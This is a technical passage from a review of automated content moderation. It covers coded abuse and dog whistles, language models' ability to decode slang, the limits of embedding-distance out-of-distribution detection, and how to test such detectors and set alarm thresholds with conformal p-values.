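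$$U(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha(d-\beta)}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how steeply it falls and $\beta$ is the level at which half the readers lose the meaning. If $D(d)$ is the probability that a detector flags the message, a writer who wants to reach many people does best where $U(d)\,(1-D(d))$ is highest. The value of $\beta$ depends on the audience, because people with shared references can follow more heavily altered text. The paper's *majority understandable modulation* is the level beyond which most readers can no longer follow most of what they read.

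To test the model, Fillies and colleagues wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and asked GPT-4o which words contributed most to its judgment that they were false. A researcher then altered one to five of those words in each sentence, using seven kinds of alteration, to produce 700 items. Seven language models judged whether each item contained misinformation. In a separate test, the models tried to restore the original words.

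The type of alteration mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-4o-mini missed half the sentences when they contained about 2.7 code words each, but its recovery of meaning fell below half at only 0.85. (These numbers are fractional because they come from fitted curves.) With a single code word, the model restored the original in only 40% of cases. Unusual spellings had much less effect. With five words respelled, the model still flagged more than 80% of the sentences and could restore most of the words.

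Newer models were not clearly harder to mislead. It took the fewest code words to halve detection by Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 1.7 for each. The figure for GPT-4o-mini is uncertain because the paper gives both 2.7 and 3.7.

The study didn't measure distances, but it suggests which coded posts a distance-based detector might find. Respelled words are unusual strings, so they may increase a post's distance from the labelled examples, and the classifier may recognise the abuse anyway. When a hostile sentence contains a single code word, the other words are hostile enough to keep the post near abusive examples. The lanterns post has no hostile vocabulary left, so it fits neither case.

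At 2.7 code words, where half the sentences escaped detection, the fitted curve suggests that GPT-4o-mini could recover almost none of the meaning. A reader with no more context than the model wouldn't understand the sentences either, so the writer needs readers who have learned the code elsewhere. They may have learned it from other posts on the same platform, which a moderation team can search.

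These findings need confirmation on abuse and with human readers. Fillies and colleagues used language models in place of human readers, and the restoration test was strict, requiring 95% similarity to the original words. Misinformation also differs from abuse in that replacing the key words of a false claim can leave a sentence that makes no recognisable claim, and a model that stops calling it misinformation may be responding to that.

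### Dog whistles and the models that decode them

People used ordinary words as code before automated moderation existed. A *dog whistle* is an expression with one meaning for the general public and another, often hateful, for an in-group. For example, some antisemites use "cosmopolitan" to mean "Jewish". The ordinary meaning lets the speaker deny having meant anything else.

Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, compiled a glossary of 340 dog whistles and asked GPT-3 what they meant. GPT-3 gave the covert meaning in 8.5% of its answers when the prompt contained neither a definition of dog whistles nor a hint that the meaning was secret, and in 54.3% when the prompt contained both. Averaged over all prompts, it did better on expressions from formal politics (56%) than on those from informal online speech (29%), which are closer to what a platform moderates.

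They also filled 237 hateful sentence templates with a group's ordinary name, a slur or a dog whistle. Perspective API rated the sentences with dog whistles as less toxic on average than the others. Only the word for the group changed, so the classifier had been relying partly on that word.

In one task from *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024), models had to say whether a sentence contained a dog whistle, which expression it was and what it meant. The best models recognised that a dog whistle was present in about 87% of 100 test sentences, compared with 67% for paid crowdworkers. On defining the dog whistle, the best model's F1 score was 73.5, compared with 29.7 for the crowdworkers.

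In the second task, the researchers gave the model an expression and its coded meaning, and asked which of about ten sentences used it that way. When they kept only the answers that GPT-4 repeated over several runs, 96.2% of the sentences it marked as coded were correct, but it missed more of the coded sentences. They then applied the method to 100,000 passages from Reddit and the US Congress and collected 16,550 coded uses. In a manual check of 400, the precision was 85.3%. Some of the errors were new codes, in which the word was a dog whistle but had a different target from the one in the glossary.

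These models are now old, but even a new one can't have been trained on an explanation of a code invented last week, so it would have to infer the meaning from use. De Kock and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.3 could do this. Given only a word and a general definition of in-group language, the model correctly defined 44.7% of the terms from the misogynist forum. With full instructions, the name of the forum and ten posts containing the word, it correctly defined 90.3%. With the same kinds of information, it defined only 73.5% of the terms from a white supremacist forum correctly, perhaps because users there rely more on acronyms and symbols, which context does little to explain.

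Ten example posts help only if some of them use the word in its coded sense. For "apache", which refers to a transphobic meme on the forum, all ten examples happened to be about helicopters. A platform that looked up recent uses of "lanterns" would have a worse version of this problem, because nearly all would be about lamps.

*Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) tested models on 1,024 sentences containing queer slang. The models scored below the human upper bound, and did worse when they weren't given the sentence or told the subject area. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026) tested models on made-up slang inserted into tweets about opioids. The models could not have learned these words in training, so they had to rely on context. A moderation team could run the same kind of test with invented codes for abuse.

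### Whether distance answers the right question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that failures like the lanterns post come from a flaw in the method and are not just unlucky exceptions. A team wants to know whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data, but distance measures whether the network's internal representation of the input is unusual. Distance therefore misses a new kind of input whenever the network represents it in the same way as an old one.

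In the simplest demonstration, an image classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was tested on dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. The classifier was about 95% accurate on its own three classes, but its training didn't require it to tell cats from dogs, so its features for dogs overlapped with those for cats.

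Li and colleagues then estimated how well any detector could do with the embeddings of larger image models. They trained a linear classifier on embeddings of familiar and unfamiliar images, labelled as such. A real detector has no such labels, yet even this classifier could not fully separate the most similar sets. In the largest model, trained on internet-scale data, the overlap still caused an error of more than 5%. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, since a linear classifier can miss a curved boundary that another method might find.

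The second problem is that, even when the embedding contains the difference, a moderation team can't choose the right directions for a kind of abuse it has never seen. When the researchers used the unfamiliar images to choose the most informative directions, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

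All the paper's evidence about distance comes from images. Its one language experiment tested a model's confidence instead. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another left more than 90% of the examples from two other datasets unflagged. One of those datasets, SNLI, uses the same task and the same three labels, so the model may have classified many of its examples correctly.

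This suggests a defence of using distance, because a moderation team may only need a warning when the classifier's decision is unreliable, whether or not the post comes from another distribution. On this view, distance fails only when it doesn't flag a post that the classifier gets wrong. It doesn't need to flag a new football chant that lies among harmless chants and that the classifier correctly passes.

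The dog example already weakens this reply, because a classifier that knows only airplanes, cats and trucks must mislabel every dog. Ming, Yin and Li (2021) test the reply more directly in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using photographs in which 70% of the waterbirds appeared against water and 70% of the landbirds against land. Then they showed it landscapes with no birds. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar photographs, Mahalanobis distance failed to flag 69% of these landscapes as unfamiliar, but missed less than 1% of images unrelated to the training photographs.

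The network labelled about 94% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds, although any label was wrong because the scenes contained no bird. Distance failed to flag many of these errors because the inputs shared a background with the training data. In the lanterns post, the talk of streets and lights may have the same effect as the water background.

A large distance is a good reason to doubt the classifier's answer, whatever distribution the post came from, so the reply is right about alarms. But when no alarm goes off, the team has learned only that the post resembles earlier ones in the features the embedding records. Some tests have even ranked abuse as more familiar than harmless text, so the team can't assume that few errors go unnoticed.

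### Where the missing information can come from

A platform needs information from outside the post to tell the two meanings of the lanterns sentence apart. Suppose 1,000 users post the sentence, 20 of them as coded abuse and 980 to talk about lamps. From the text alone, the platform can only estimate that each post has a 2% chance of being abusive.

Now suppose that 12 of the coded posts and 49 of the others are replies to news about families moving into the street. A post in such a thread then has a $12/(12+49)$ chance of being coded, or about 20%. If 6 of those 12 and only 1 of those 49 come from people who have attacked the group before, the chance for a reply from one of those people is $6/7$, or about 86%. The two clues together are strong evidence that a post is coded, but only 6 of the 20 coded posts have both.

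A reply often makes sense only alongside the message it answers, so the thread is the natural first place to look. The evidence that threads help is indirect. The slang studies show that a sentence helps to explain a word, and de Kock and colleagues show that other posts containing the word help more, but none of these studies tested whole conversations. Context can also increase false positives. When de Kock and colleagues asked models whether a word belonged to a forum's in-group language, adding example posts made most models find more of the true terms but also wrongly accept more ordinary words. They suggest that the prompt may be the cause, because it identified the posts as coming from an extremist forum.

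**The author's other posts.** Who uses an expression can indicate what it means. Mendelsohn and colleagues tracked the average political position of members of Congress who used particular racial dog whistles. "Property rights" became associated with more conservative speakers from the 1960s and "welfare reform" from the 1990s, which suggests the phrases took on their coded meanings at different times.

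An author's history can also help to separate people who use a code from people who criticise it. Most of the remaining false positives in Kruk and colleagues' dataset were passages that referred to the coded meaning without aiming to discriminate, such as a speech warning that the fight against terrorism could become a war on Islam. None of these studies tested whether an author's past posts improve decisions about a new one. Roblox's Sentinel combines scores across a user's messages, but it relies on some of them resembling known harm. Using an author's history also risks treating users with a bad record unfairly, because they may mean a post literally, as in a complaint about a street lamp.

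If people start using "lanterns" in arguments about immigration, the words that typically surround it change, even though each post looks ordinary. A team can track this change by averaging the word's contextual embeddings each month. If a share $p$ of its uses carry the new sense, the average moves by $p$ times the distance between the average embeddings of the two senses. If that distance is 1, the average shifts by only 0.01 on a site where 1% of uses are coded, which is easily lost in ordinary variation, but by 0.6 in a single community where 60% are coded. Comparing usage within each community therefore makes the change easier to detect.

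Franzese and colleagues similarly criticise existing methods for detecting changes in meaning. These methods often assume that a whole population replaces one sense with another, whereas abusive senses tend to spread within particular online groups. Their lexicon lists 117 senses, 44 of them derogatory, for 19 words, and draws on dated newspapers and online posts. It could help researchers test a usage monitor, but the paper doesn't test one, so it is unknown how early such a monitor would detect a new code.

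Members of a targeted group may learn a code before anyone at the platform does, often because somebody has used it against them. Mendelsohn and colleagues point out that people who use a code have little reason to explain it, and the crowdworkers' poor results suggest that ordinary users won't reliably notice it. For content that promotes eating disorders, Shaveet and colleagues propose pairing clinicians with people who have current, first-hand knowledge of the material. Those people would explain what a signal means, and the clinicians would judge whether it promotes harmful behaviour. Shaveet and colleagues also want people to be able to contribute examples while using their usual apps. The proposal is plausible but untested, and no study here measures how quickly or accurately targeted groups report new codes.

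One good report could still be valuable, because the hardest part for a model is discovering the coded meaning. When Kruk and colleagues gave GPT-4 the meaning, it could pick out coded uses with high precision. A platform could give a model the report's explanation, have it search recent posts, and ask moderators to check the results. Blocking the word would be much cruder. Franzese and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which keyword matching produced false-positive rates of up to 76% when separating hate speech from other offensive language.

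## Testing whether the detector finds new abuse

A detector can reach a high AUROC without recognising new language, because the posts it should find often differ from the familiar ones in source or length, and it can separate them by those differences. Two studies from 2026 suggest that the choice of test posts can strongly affect results. *Trust The Typical* reports that a method based on closeness to harmless text separates toxic text from it almost perfectly. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* finds that distance from harmless text can rank toxic text as more familiar than harmless text. Both studies measure distance from reference sets meant to contain only harmless text, so they test whether distance can identify toxic text, not whether it shows that a classifier is extrapolating.

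### How T3 measures distance from safe prompts

The method in *Trust The Typical*, called T3, starts from about 40,000 safe requests to AI assistants. Safe prompts count as ID and harmful texts as OOD. Three encoders embed each text, and in each embedding T3 computes four numbers:

1. *Precision* uses a ball around every safe example that reaches its $k$-th nearest safe neighbour. It is 1 if the new text lies inside any of these balls and 0 otherwise.
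2. *Density* measures how many of those balls contain the new text.
3. *Recall* uses a ball around the new text that reaches its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other texts in the test. It is the share of safe examples inside this ball.
4. *Coverage* is 1 if that ball contains any safe example and 0 otherwise.

T3 then learns which combinations of these twelve numbers are usual for safe text and flags texts whose combination is unusual. On six collections of toxic text, its better version had an AUROC of at least 0.96. At 95% recall, T3's reported false-alarm rate was 2.0% on OffensEval and 3.5% on Davidson, two collections of offensive tweets. The paper compares these with 75.2% and 61.7% for DuoGuard, a safety model described as the "best baseline". But another baseline in the paper, Perspective API, did much better than DuoGuard on Davidson, at 10.7%, and slightly better than T3 on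 Civil Comments (14.1% against 17.2%).

These percentages may not be false-alarm rates. In another test, T3 had to separate toxic prompts from safe but sensitive ones in a collection called OR-Bench, and the paper reports rates of 22.17% and 25.17% for its two versions. Those rates match 133 and 151 of the 600 toxic prompts, but no whole number of the 1,500 safe prompts gives either one. They therefore appear to be miss rates, the share of toxic prompts that T3 missed when it let 95% of the safe ones through. If the other results use the same calculation, T3 missed 2.0% of the OffensEval posts while flagging 5% of safe prompts. That would still be a very good result, but with more false alarms than the paper claims.

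The plain distances did much worse. On the six toxicity collections, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.73, and nearest-neighbour distance had 0.77 to 0.84. Mahalanobis distance also had an error rate of 96 to 98%, though it is unclear which kind of error this measures.

In a separate experiment in the same paper, Mahalanobis distance does far better, with an AUROC of 0.944 against 0.733 for Euclidean distance on 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts. The paper doesn't specify where the toxic texts came from or explain the gap. One possible cause is an overfitted covariance matrix. When the matrix is estimated from 10,000 Gaussian examples in 1,024 dimensions, the average squared distance is about 1,024 for those examples and 1,141 for new ones. That difference alone would separate two equally safe sets of texts with an AUROC of about 0.96. Overfitting would explain the result only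 if the covariance was estimated from the same 10,000 safe texts used in the comparison, which the paper doesn't specify.

### Tweets against assistant prompts

In T3's toxicity tests, the harmful texts are mostly tweets and comments, while the safe ones are requests to an assistant. A request such as "Summarise this article in three sentences" differs from almost any tweet, hateful or friendly. A detector that flagged every tweet and no requests would therefore get a perfect score on OffensEval. The paper doesn't test T3 on harmless tweets from the same collection.

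The same problem affects its test on 14 languages. T3's AUROC was about 0.98 in each, using a reference set that the paper describes as English. But the test included no harmless Japanese texts, for example, so we can't tell whether T3 was detecting toxicity or just the Japanese language.

T3 did worse on some harmful texts that look more like its safe ones. Its AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.73 on BeaverTails and XSTest, two collections of mainly questions to assistants. But it reached about 0.96 on AdvBench, which also consists of requests, so a difference in style can't fully explain T3's scores. It reached 0.91 to 0.93 on OR-Bench, where the safe and toxic prompts come from the same benchmark, although the paper doesn't match their lengths.

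The hardest test used pairs of assistant responses, one that people had preferred and one they had rejected. T3 and every other method scored about 0.5. The paper attributes this to profanity in many of the preferred responses, which makes the "safe" and "harmful" examples overlap. A moderation team can expect the same overlap, because swearing is common in harmless posts on most platforms.

T3 may also benefit from testing many similar texts at once. Recall and coverage depend on the other texts in the test. If those include thousands of toxic tweets, each tweet has close neighbours, so the ball around it is small and probably contains no safe prompts. When T3 used only precision and density, which don't depend on the other test texts, its reported error rate rose from under 2% to between 21 and 35% on four collections. A new kind of abuse would usually start with a few posts. With $k =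 5$ and only three similar posts in the day's traffic, the ball would have to reach ordinary posts and could then include safe examples.

### Toxic and harmless text from one source

*Useful Features, Backward Scores* mostly avoids the difference in source by comparing hateful tweets with other tweets from the same collection, and toxic messages to a chatbot with harmless ones. It treats the hateful or toxic class as OOD, even if the language model has seen a lot of similar text in training. The reference set contains 200 to 250 harmless texts, or 500 for Civil Comments.

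The study's main detector describes each text with nine numbers, rather than an ordinary text embedding. The numbers summarise how a small language model's internal representation of the text changes from layer to layer. The detector then computes the text's Mahalanobis distance from the harmless examples.

To control for length, the study sorts the texts into up to ten bins by token count and draws equal numbers of ID and OOD texts from each bin. With this control, one spam detector's AUROC fell from 0.919 to 0.530, close to chance. The spam messages were originally more than twice as long as the ordinary ones, so the detector apparently relied mostly on length. Another detector improved from 0.528 to 0.805 on the same task, so a difference in length can also hide a useful signal.

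Matching discards data, because bins with few texts of one class contribute little. For the main detector, only 30% of the spam test data remained, and the result may not hold for very short or very long messages.

The study also fixes the direction of the score in advance, so that a larger distance counts as more unfamiliar. With matched lengths, distance had an AUROC of 0.444 on hateful tweets, which means that hateful tweets tended to score as less unfamiliar than the other tweets. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same nine numbers, so the numbers did contain some information about hate. On Civil Comments, distance had an AUROC of 0.467 (95% interval 0.448 to 0.487).

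These reversals are small. In the Civil Comments test, the toxic comment had the larger distance in about 47 of every 100 pairs, so a moderator who started with the most distant comments would do slightly worse than one who picked comments at random. An earlier test on other Civil Comments data scored 0.478, but its interval included 0.5. The result for toxic chatbot messages (0.457) was also inconclusive.

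Treating small distances as suspicious, instead of large ones, would raise the 0.444 result to 0.556 but lower the spam result from 0.742 to 0.258. A team needs labelled abuse to know which direction is right, so it can't choose in advance for a kind of abuse that nobody has seen yet.

### How a more distant group can score as closer

The centre of the hateful tweets was farther from the harmless examples than the centre of the other test tweets was, but the hateful tweets were less spread out.

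A one-dimensional example shows how this can reverse the ranking. Suppose the reference examples are centred at 0. Five new harmless posts are at −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, so they are also centred at 0. Three hateful posts are at 0.5, 1 and 1.5, so they are centred at 1. Each hateful post is farther from 0 than only one harmless post, the one at 0, so the AUROC is $3/15 = 0.20$.

For any group of posts, the average squared distance from the reference centre splits into two parts:

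$$\text{average squared distance} = \text{squared distance of the group's centre} + \text{spread around that centre}.$$

In the example, the harmless posts average $0 + 8 = 8$, and the hateful ones average about $1 + 0.17 = 1.17$. In the test on real tweets, the position of the hateful group's centre raised its average by 0.38 relative to the harmless group's, but its smaller spread lowered it by 2.08.

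The study then moved the hateful tweets' points away from their own centre until the two groups had equal spread, which raised the AUROC from 0.444 to 0.545. On spam, where the OOD group was originally more spread out, equalising the spread lowered the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636. The procedure requires knowing which texts are hateful, so a platform couldn't use it as a correction.

The study doesn't establish why the hateful tweets are less spread out. One plausible reason is that harmless posts cover every topic on a site, while abusive posts often share a few targets and phrases. If so, the reversal could occur on many platforms. It could also affect nearest-neighbour distances as well as distances from a single centre, because a compact group of abusive posts can lie in a part of the embedding where harmless examples are dense. Every post in the group would then have a small nearest-neighbour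 distance.

### Where distance worked

The study also measured nearest-neighbour distance in the language model's last layer, which is closer to what a moderation team would use. All the AUROCs below are for texts of similar length.

| Familiar texts | Texts to find | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis on nine features |
|---|---|---|---|
| World news | Sports news | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Ordinary text messages | Spam | 0.89 | 0.74 |
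| Five kinds of request to an assistant | Two other kinds | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| 50 kinds of banking question | 27 other kinds | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary tweets | Hateful tweets | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Harmless chatbot messages | Toxic ones | 0.30 | 0.46 |

Nearest-neighbour distance worked well when the unfamiliar texts had their own subject and vocabulary, and badly when the difference was in tone or in a fine distinction between similar questions. A new kind of abuse could resemble either case. Recruitment for a fraud scheme might stand out as spam does, but hostile remarks about a football match would use mostly the same words as harmless ones.

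The reversal doesn't always occur. In ten further evaluations with the nine-feature detector, five AUROCs were clearly above chance and five were inconclusive. The inconclusive results included those for two collections of offensive and toxic text, with AUROCs of 0.477 and 0.460. A single researcher did the study, and its largest model has 4 billion parameters.

### What could explain the opposite results

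Both studies tested toxic texts from Civil Comments. T3 scored 0.968 and the nine-feature distance scored 0.467, but the tests differed in nearly everything else:

| | *Trust The Typical* | *Useful Features, Backward Scores* |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless texts in the test | Assistant prompts | Other Civil Comments |
| Reference set | About 40,000 prompts | 500 comments |
| Features | Neighbourhoods in three text embeddings | Changes between layers of one language model |
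| Lengths matched | No | Yes |

Whether the abusive and harmless texts came from the same source probably explains much of the difference in scores. The closest comparison is between the two nearest-neighbour results, which both used Qwen3 models of about 0.6 billion parameters. Nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.80 at separating toxic comments from assistant prompts, but only 0.49 and 0.30 at separating hateful tweets and toxic chatbot messages from harmless texts of the same source. The comparison is imperfect because the datasets differ and one of the models had been trained specifically as a text encoder. The size of the reference set probably matters less, since T3 reached an AUROC of about 0.90 with only 1,000 safe prompts. Length matching explains little of the low score in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, because without it the nine-feature distance still reached only 0.496 on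 Civil Comments.

Neither study isolates the effect of source by testing one detector on the same toxic texts against harmless texts from two different sources. Researchers could start by running T3 unchanged on the harmless Civil Comments. If it flagged them about as often as the toxic ones, its high score would mostly reflect the difference between comments and prompts. Researchers could then rebuild T3's reference set from harmless comments and repeat the test. If T3 still distinguished toxic comments from harmless ones of matched length, its success could be attributed to its features.

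### Classifiers tested on later posts

Neither study tests whether a detector finds abuse that appeared after its reference set was collected. One way to test this, from research on abuse classifiers, is to train on earlier posts and test on later ones.

*Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2023) compared such time splits with random splits on five datasets in four languages. The figures are the changes in macro F1 when the test used later posts instead of random ones.

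| Dataset | Period covered | Change in macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| English tweets, sexism and racism | 33 months | −16.9 points |
| Italian tweets, hate speech | 26 months | −9.7 |
| Spanish tweets, hate speech | 10 months | −0.8 |
| Chinese posts, sexism | 8 years | −0.7 |
| English tweets, abuse and hate | 10 days | −0.5 |

Franzese and colleagues describe sharp drops over time as a consistent finding, but the Chinese dataset is an exception. Jin and colleagues suggest that its narrow subject may have kept its language more stable. A platform should therefore measure the decline on its own posts, separately for each kind of abuse.

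The largest drop understates how much worse the classifier became at finding abuse. About a third of the tweets in that dataset are abusive, so the reported accuracy and recall imply that the share of abusive tweets it found fell from roughly 74% to 34%. The fine-tuned classifier had learned patterns that no longer held in the later tweets. Those tweets were apparently not harder in themselves, because a 30-billion-parameter language model that hadn't been trained on the dataset scored 7 points higher on them than on the random sample.

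For their time split, Jin and colleagues sorted abusive and harmless posts separately by date and put the earliest 70% of each into the training set. This keeps the share of abuse constant, but the two classes can end up with different cutoff dates. A classifier could then learn to treat mentions of an event from a certain month as a sign that a post is harmless. Using a single cutoff date for both classes avoids this.

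*No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) used a cleaner design on 256,173 comments submitted to a German newspaper, including those that moderators rejected. The researchers reserved comments from the last eight months for testing and built two training sets of equal size. One contained only earlier comments, and the other drew on the whole period but included none of the test comments. Any difference in performance should therefore come from the age of the training data, not its amount.

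Classifiers trained before the COVID-19 pandemic did much worse on comments written during it, when words such as "quarantine" suddenly became common. This new vocabulary could disrupt the classifiers even though most of it was presumably harmless. A modern encoder might cope better, because these classifiers relied on counts of 3,000 common words and word pairs and couldn't use words they hadn't seen.

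These studies tested only classifiers. Their results don't show whether the posts that the classifiers got wrong were farther from the training examples, which a team needs to know before it relies on distance.

### A test that isolates unfamiliar language

No published study here combines all the necessary controls, but together they suggest a test that a platform can run on its own data.

The team chooses a single cutoff date, then trains the classifier and builds the reference set using only posts from before it. All the test posts, including the familiar ones, should come from after the cutoff. If the familiar posts came from before it and the new abuse from after, the detector could score well by recognising recent news topics rather than new abuse.

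**Held-out language and harms.** Most new posts use familiar words, so the team should also create unfamiliar test cases by choosing some slang terms and some kinds of harm and removing every example of them from the training data and the reference set. If "frimble" is one of the terms, the team must also remove posts containing its plural and common misspellings. The team must then retrain the classifier, since its embedding would otherwise still reflect the removed posts.

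When a code is an ordinary word, such as "lanterns", the team should remove only the posts that use it as a code and keep the ones about lamps. Removing both would make the word itself look unfamiliar and the test far too easy.

Testing with invented words avoids the risk that the term already appeared in a general encoder's training data. The team can replace the key word in familiar insults with "frimble" and an adjective in friendly posts with "zindle". Each changed post has almost the same length, topic and style as its original, so any rise in distance must come from the new word.

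The test set needs new slang, events and hobbies that break no rules, as well as new abuse. Both count as out-of-distribution (OOD), and the team should report how well the detector finds each. It should also compute the AUROC for separating new abuse from new harmless posts. A detector that measures only unfamiliarity should score near 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank new harmless posts above new abuse.

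**Source and length.** Familiar and unfamiliar posts should come from the same platform and, where possible, the same communities. The team can match their lengths in bins, as *Useful Features, Backward Scores* does, and report results with and without matching. Another useful check is to train a simple classifier to separate the two groups using only length, punctuation and hashtags. If it does well, the groups still differ in ways unrelated to new language.

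Before looking at any test results, the team should write down the embedding, the value of $k$, the alarm threshold and the rule that larger distances mean less familiar posts. An AUROC below 0.5 then counts as a failure.

The number of held-out terms limits how much the test can show. Twenty terms with 50 posts each give 1,000 posts, but posts containing the same unfamiliar word tend to have similar distances, so the sample is closer to 20 independent observations. To estimate the uncertainty, the team should resample whole terms rather than single posts. It should also publish the result for every term, because the average could be 0.80 even if the detector never finds several of the terms.

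### Counting the classifier's errors

A detector can find most unfamiliar posts and still miss most of the classifier's mistakes. The invented results below are for 1,000 test posts at one fixed threshold.

| Group | Posts | Alarms | Classifier errors | Errors with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar posts | 600 | 30 | 40 | 4 |
| Harmless new language | 200 | 150 | 20 | 15 |
| Abuse in new words | 100 | 80 | 50 | 40 |
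| Abuse in coded ordinary words | 100 | 10 | 90 | 9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 270 | 200 | 68 |

The detector flags 240 of the 400 unfamiliar posts, or 60%, and only 5% of the familiar ones. But it flags 34% of the classifier's errors, and since it flags 27% of all posts, flagging the same number at random would catch about 27% of the errors. Most of the errors it misses are coded abuse. Excluding coded abuse, it flags 54% of the errors.

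The classifier misclassifies 132 of the 730 posts without an alarm, an error rate of 18%, compared with 25% for the posts with an alarm. In this example, the absence of an alarm would be a poor reason to trust the classifier. The error rates on live traffic would depend on how common each group is there, so the team has to weight the groups accordingly before drawing conclusions about it.

The team can use the same table to check whether distance adds anything to the classifier's own confidence. They flag the 270 posts with probabilities closest to 0.5 and count the errors among them. If they find 90 errors, confidence is the better warning overall, but distance may catch different errors. Distance is still worth using if it catches errors that the classifier makes with high confidence, such as giving an abusive "frimble" post a 2% probability of abuse.

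## Setting the alarm threshold and choosing what people review

A distance of 0.6 from the labelled examples may be unusual on one site and normal on another. To choose an alarm threshold, a team needs to know how often familiar posts would exceed each threshold it is considering and how many alarms its reviewers can handle.

### Comparing a new post with recent ones

The team can measure typical distances on *held-out posts*, which are recent posts in neither the training data nor the reference set. Using the reference posts instead could make the threshold too low, because the classifier learned from them. The team should measure distances for held-out posts exactly as it does for live posts.

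With $n$ held-out posts, the *conformal p-value* of a new post is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of held-out distances at least as large as the new one}}{n+1}.$$

If 9 of 999 held-out posts are at least as far from the labelled examples as the new post, then $p = 10/1000 = 0.01$. A small p-value means few recent posts were that far away.

If the new post comes from the same source as the held-out ones, this calculation guarantees that the probability of $p \le \alpha$ is at most $\alpha$ (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026, *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*). This is because, among 1,000 posts from one source, the new post is equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 10 in 1,000 chance of being one of the ten most distant. An alarm at $p \le 0.01$ therefore goes off for at most 1% of such posts.

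The guarantee holds for any detector, even a useless one. If a detector assigned distances at random, 1% of familiar posts would set off the alarm, and so would 1% of new abuse. The chance that a post is unfamiliar also depends on how common unfamiliar posts are, so a p-value of 0.01 does not mean that the post has a 99% chance of being unfamiliar.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that the false-alarm guarantee holds on average over all the held-out sets a team might have drawn. A team has only one set, so its true false-alarm rate may be higher than the target. With 999 held-out posts and a 1% target, the true rate lies between about 0.5% and 1.6% for nine teams in ten. With 9,999 posts, the range narrows to between 0.8% and 1.2%.

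### When ordinary posts change

The calculation requires *exchangeability*, which means that the order in which the posts arrived carries no information about their distances. Drift breaks this condition. Suppose a football tournament begins after the team has collected its held-out posts, and many harmless posts start to contain unfamiliar names. If 4% of ordinary posts now exceed the threshold instead of 1%, a site with a million posts a day gets about 40,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

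The team can check whether the threshold still fits by having moderators pick out ordinary posts from a random sample of the current week's traffic. If it does, the p-values of these posts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about 10% below 0.1. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) applies the same check to particle collisions. The p-values of known background events were clearly uneven, and giving more weight to the calibration events that best resembled the new data corrected them.

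Weighting is riskier in content moderation. If the team calculates the weights from all new posts, the weights also adapt to any new abuse in those posts, which makes that abuse look more ordinary.

Replacing the held-out posts every week or so is simpler, but it has a similar drawback. Suppose a new insult spreads to 2% of all posts, and those posts are farther from the reference set than any others. A threshold set to flag 1% of that week's posts would catch only half of the posts with the insult. Moderators should therefore read the most distant held-out posts before the team sets the threshold, and remove those that contain new language. They should keep posts that are merely odd, because removing every distant post lowers the threshold and pushes false alarms above the chosen rate.

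### A million posts and a thousand new harms

Even an accurate threshold can flag more posts than reviewers can check. The table compares two thresholds on a million posts, of which 1,000 contain a new kind of abuse.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the new abuse that sets off an alarm | 95% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate on all other posts | 5% | 0.1% |
| New abusive posts found | 950 | 400 |
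| False alarms | 49,950 | 999 |
| Total alarms | 50,900 | 1,399 |
| Share of alarms that are new abuse | 1.9% | 28.6% |

At one minute per alarm, the loose threshold takes about 850 hours of review and the strict one about 23. The strict threshold misses 600 abusive posts instead of 50, but many of them may share a word or phrase with the 400 it catches. A moderator who recognises the wording can search for other posts that use it. Searching doesn't work for a harm whose posts have no wording in common, so a looser threshold may be worth the extra review time in that case.

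The table's estimates are optimistic because they treat all other posts as familiar. Suppose 10,000 of those posts contain harmless new slang, and the strict threshold also flags 40% of them. That adds 4,000 alarms and cuts the share that are new abuse from 28.6% to 7.4%.

Instead of limiting false alarms per post, a team can limit the expected share of alarms that fall on familiar posts, called the *false discovery rate*. The standard method is the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, which sorts the p-values of $m$ posts from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

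$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\,q}{m},$$

where $q$ is the target rate. It then flags every post with a p-value of at most $p_{(k)}$. Bates and colleagues prove that this works with conformal p-values, even though they all depend on the same held-out posts.

The procedure needs a large held-out set at this scale. With 999 held-out posts, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. For a million posts and a target of 20%, at least 5,000 posts would have to reach that minimum for the procedure to flag any. In the table only 1,399 do, so it flags nothing. With 99,999 held-out posts, the minimum is 0.00001, and 50 posts at that value are enough. About ten familiar posts would reach it by chance, which is 20% of the 50.

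Hennhöfer and colleagues tested the procedure on a standard set of Space Shuttle readings, with a target of at most 20% false alarms among all alarms. It found 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its alarms were false. Abuse is much harder to separate from ordinary posts. The target also applies only to the average, as *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) emphasises, so the share of false alarms on a given day can be higher. Only alarms on familiar posts count as false, so a queue full of harmless new slang would meet the target.

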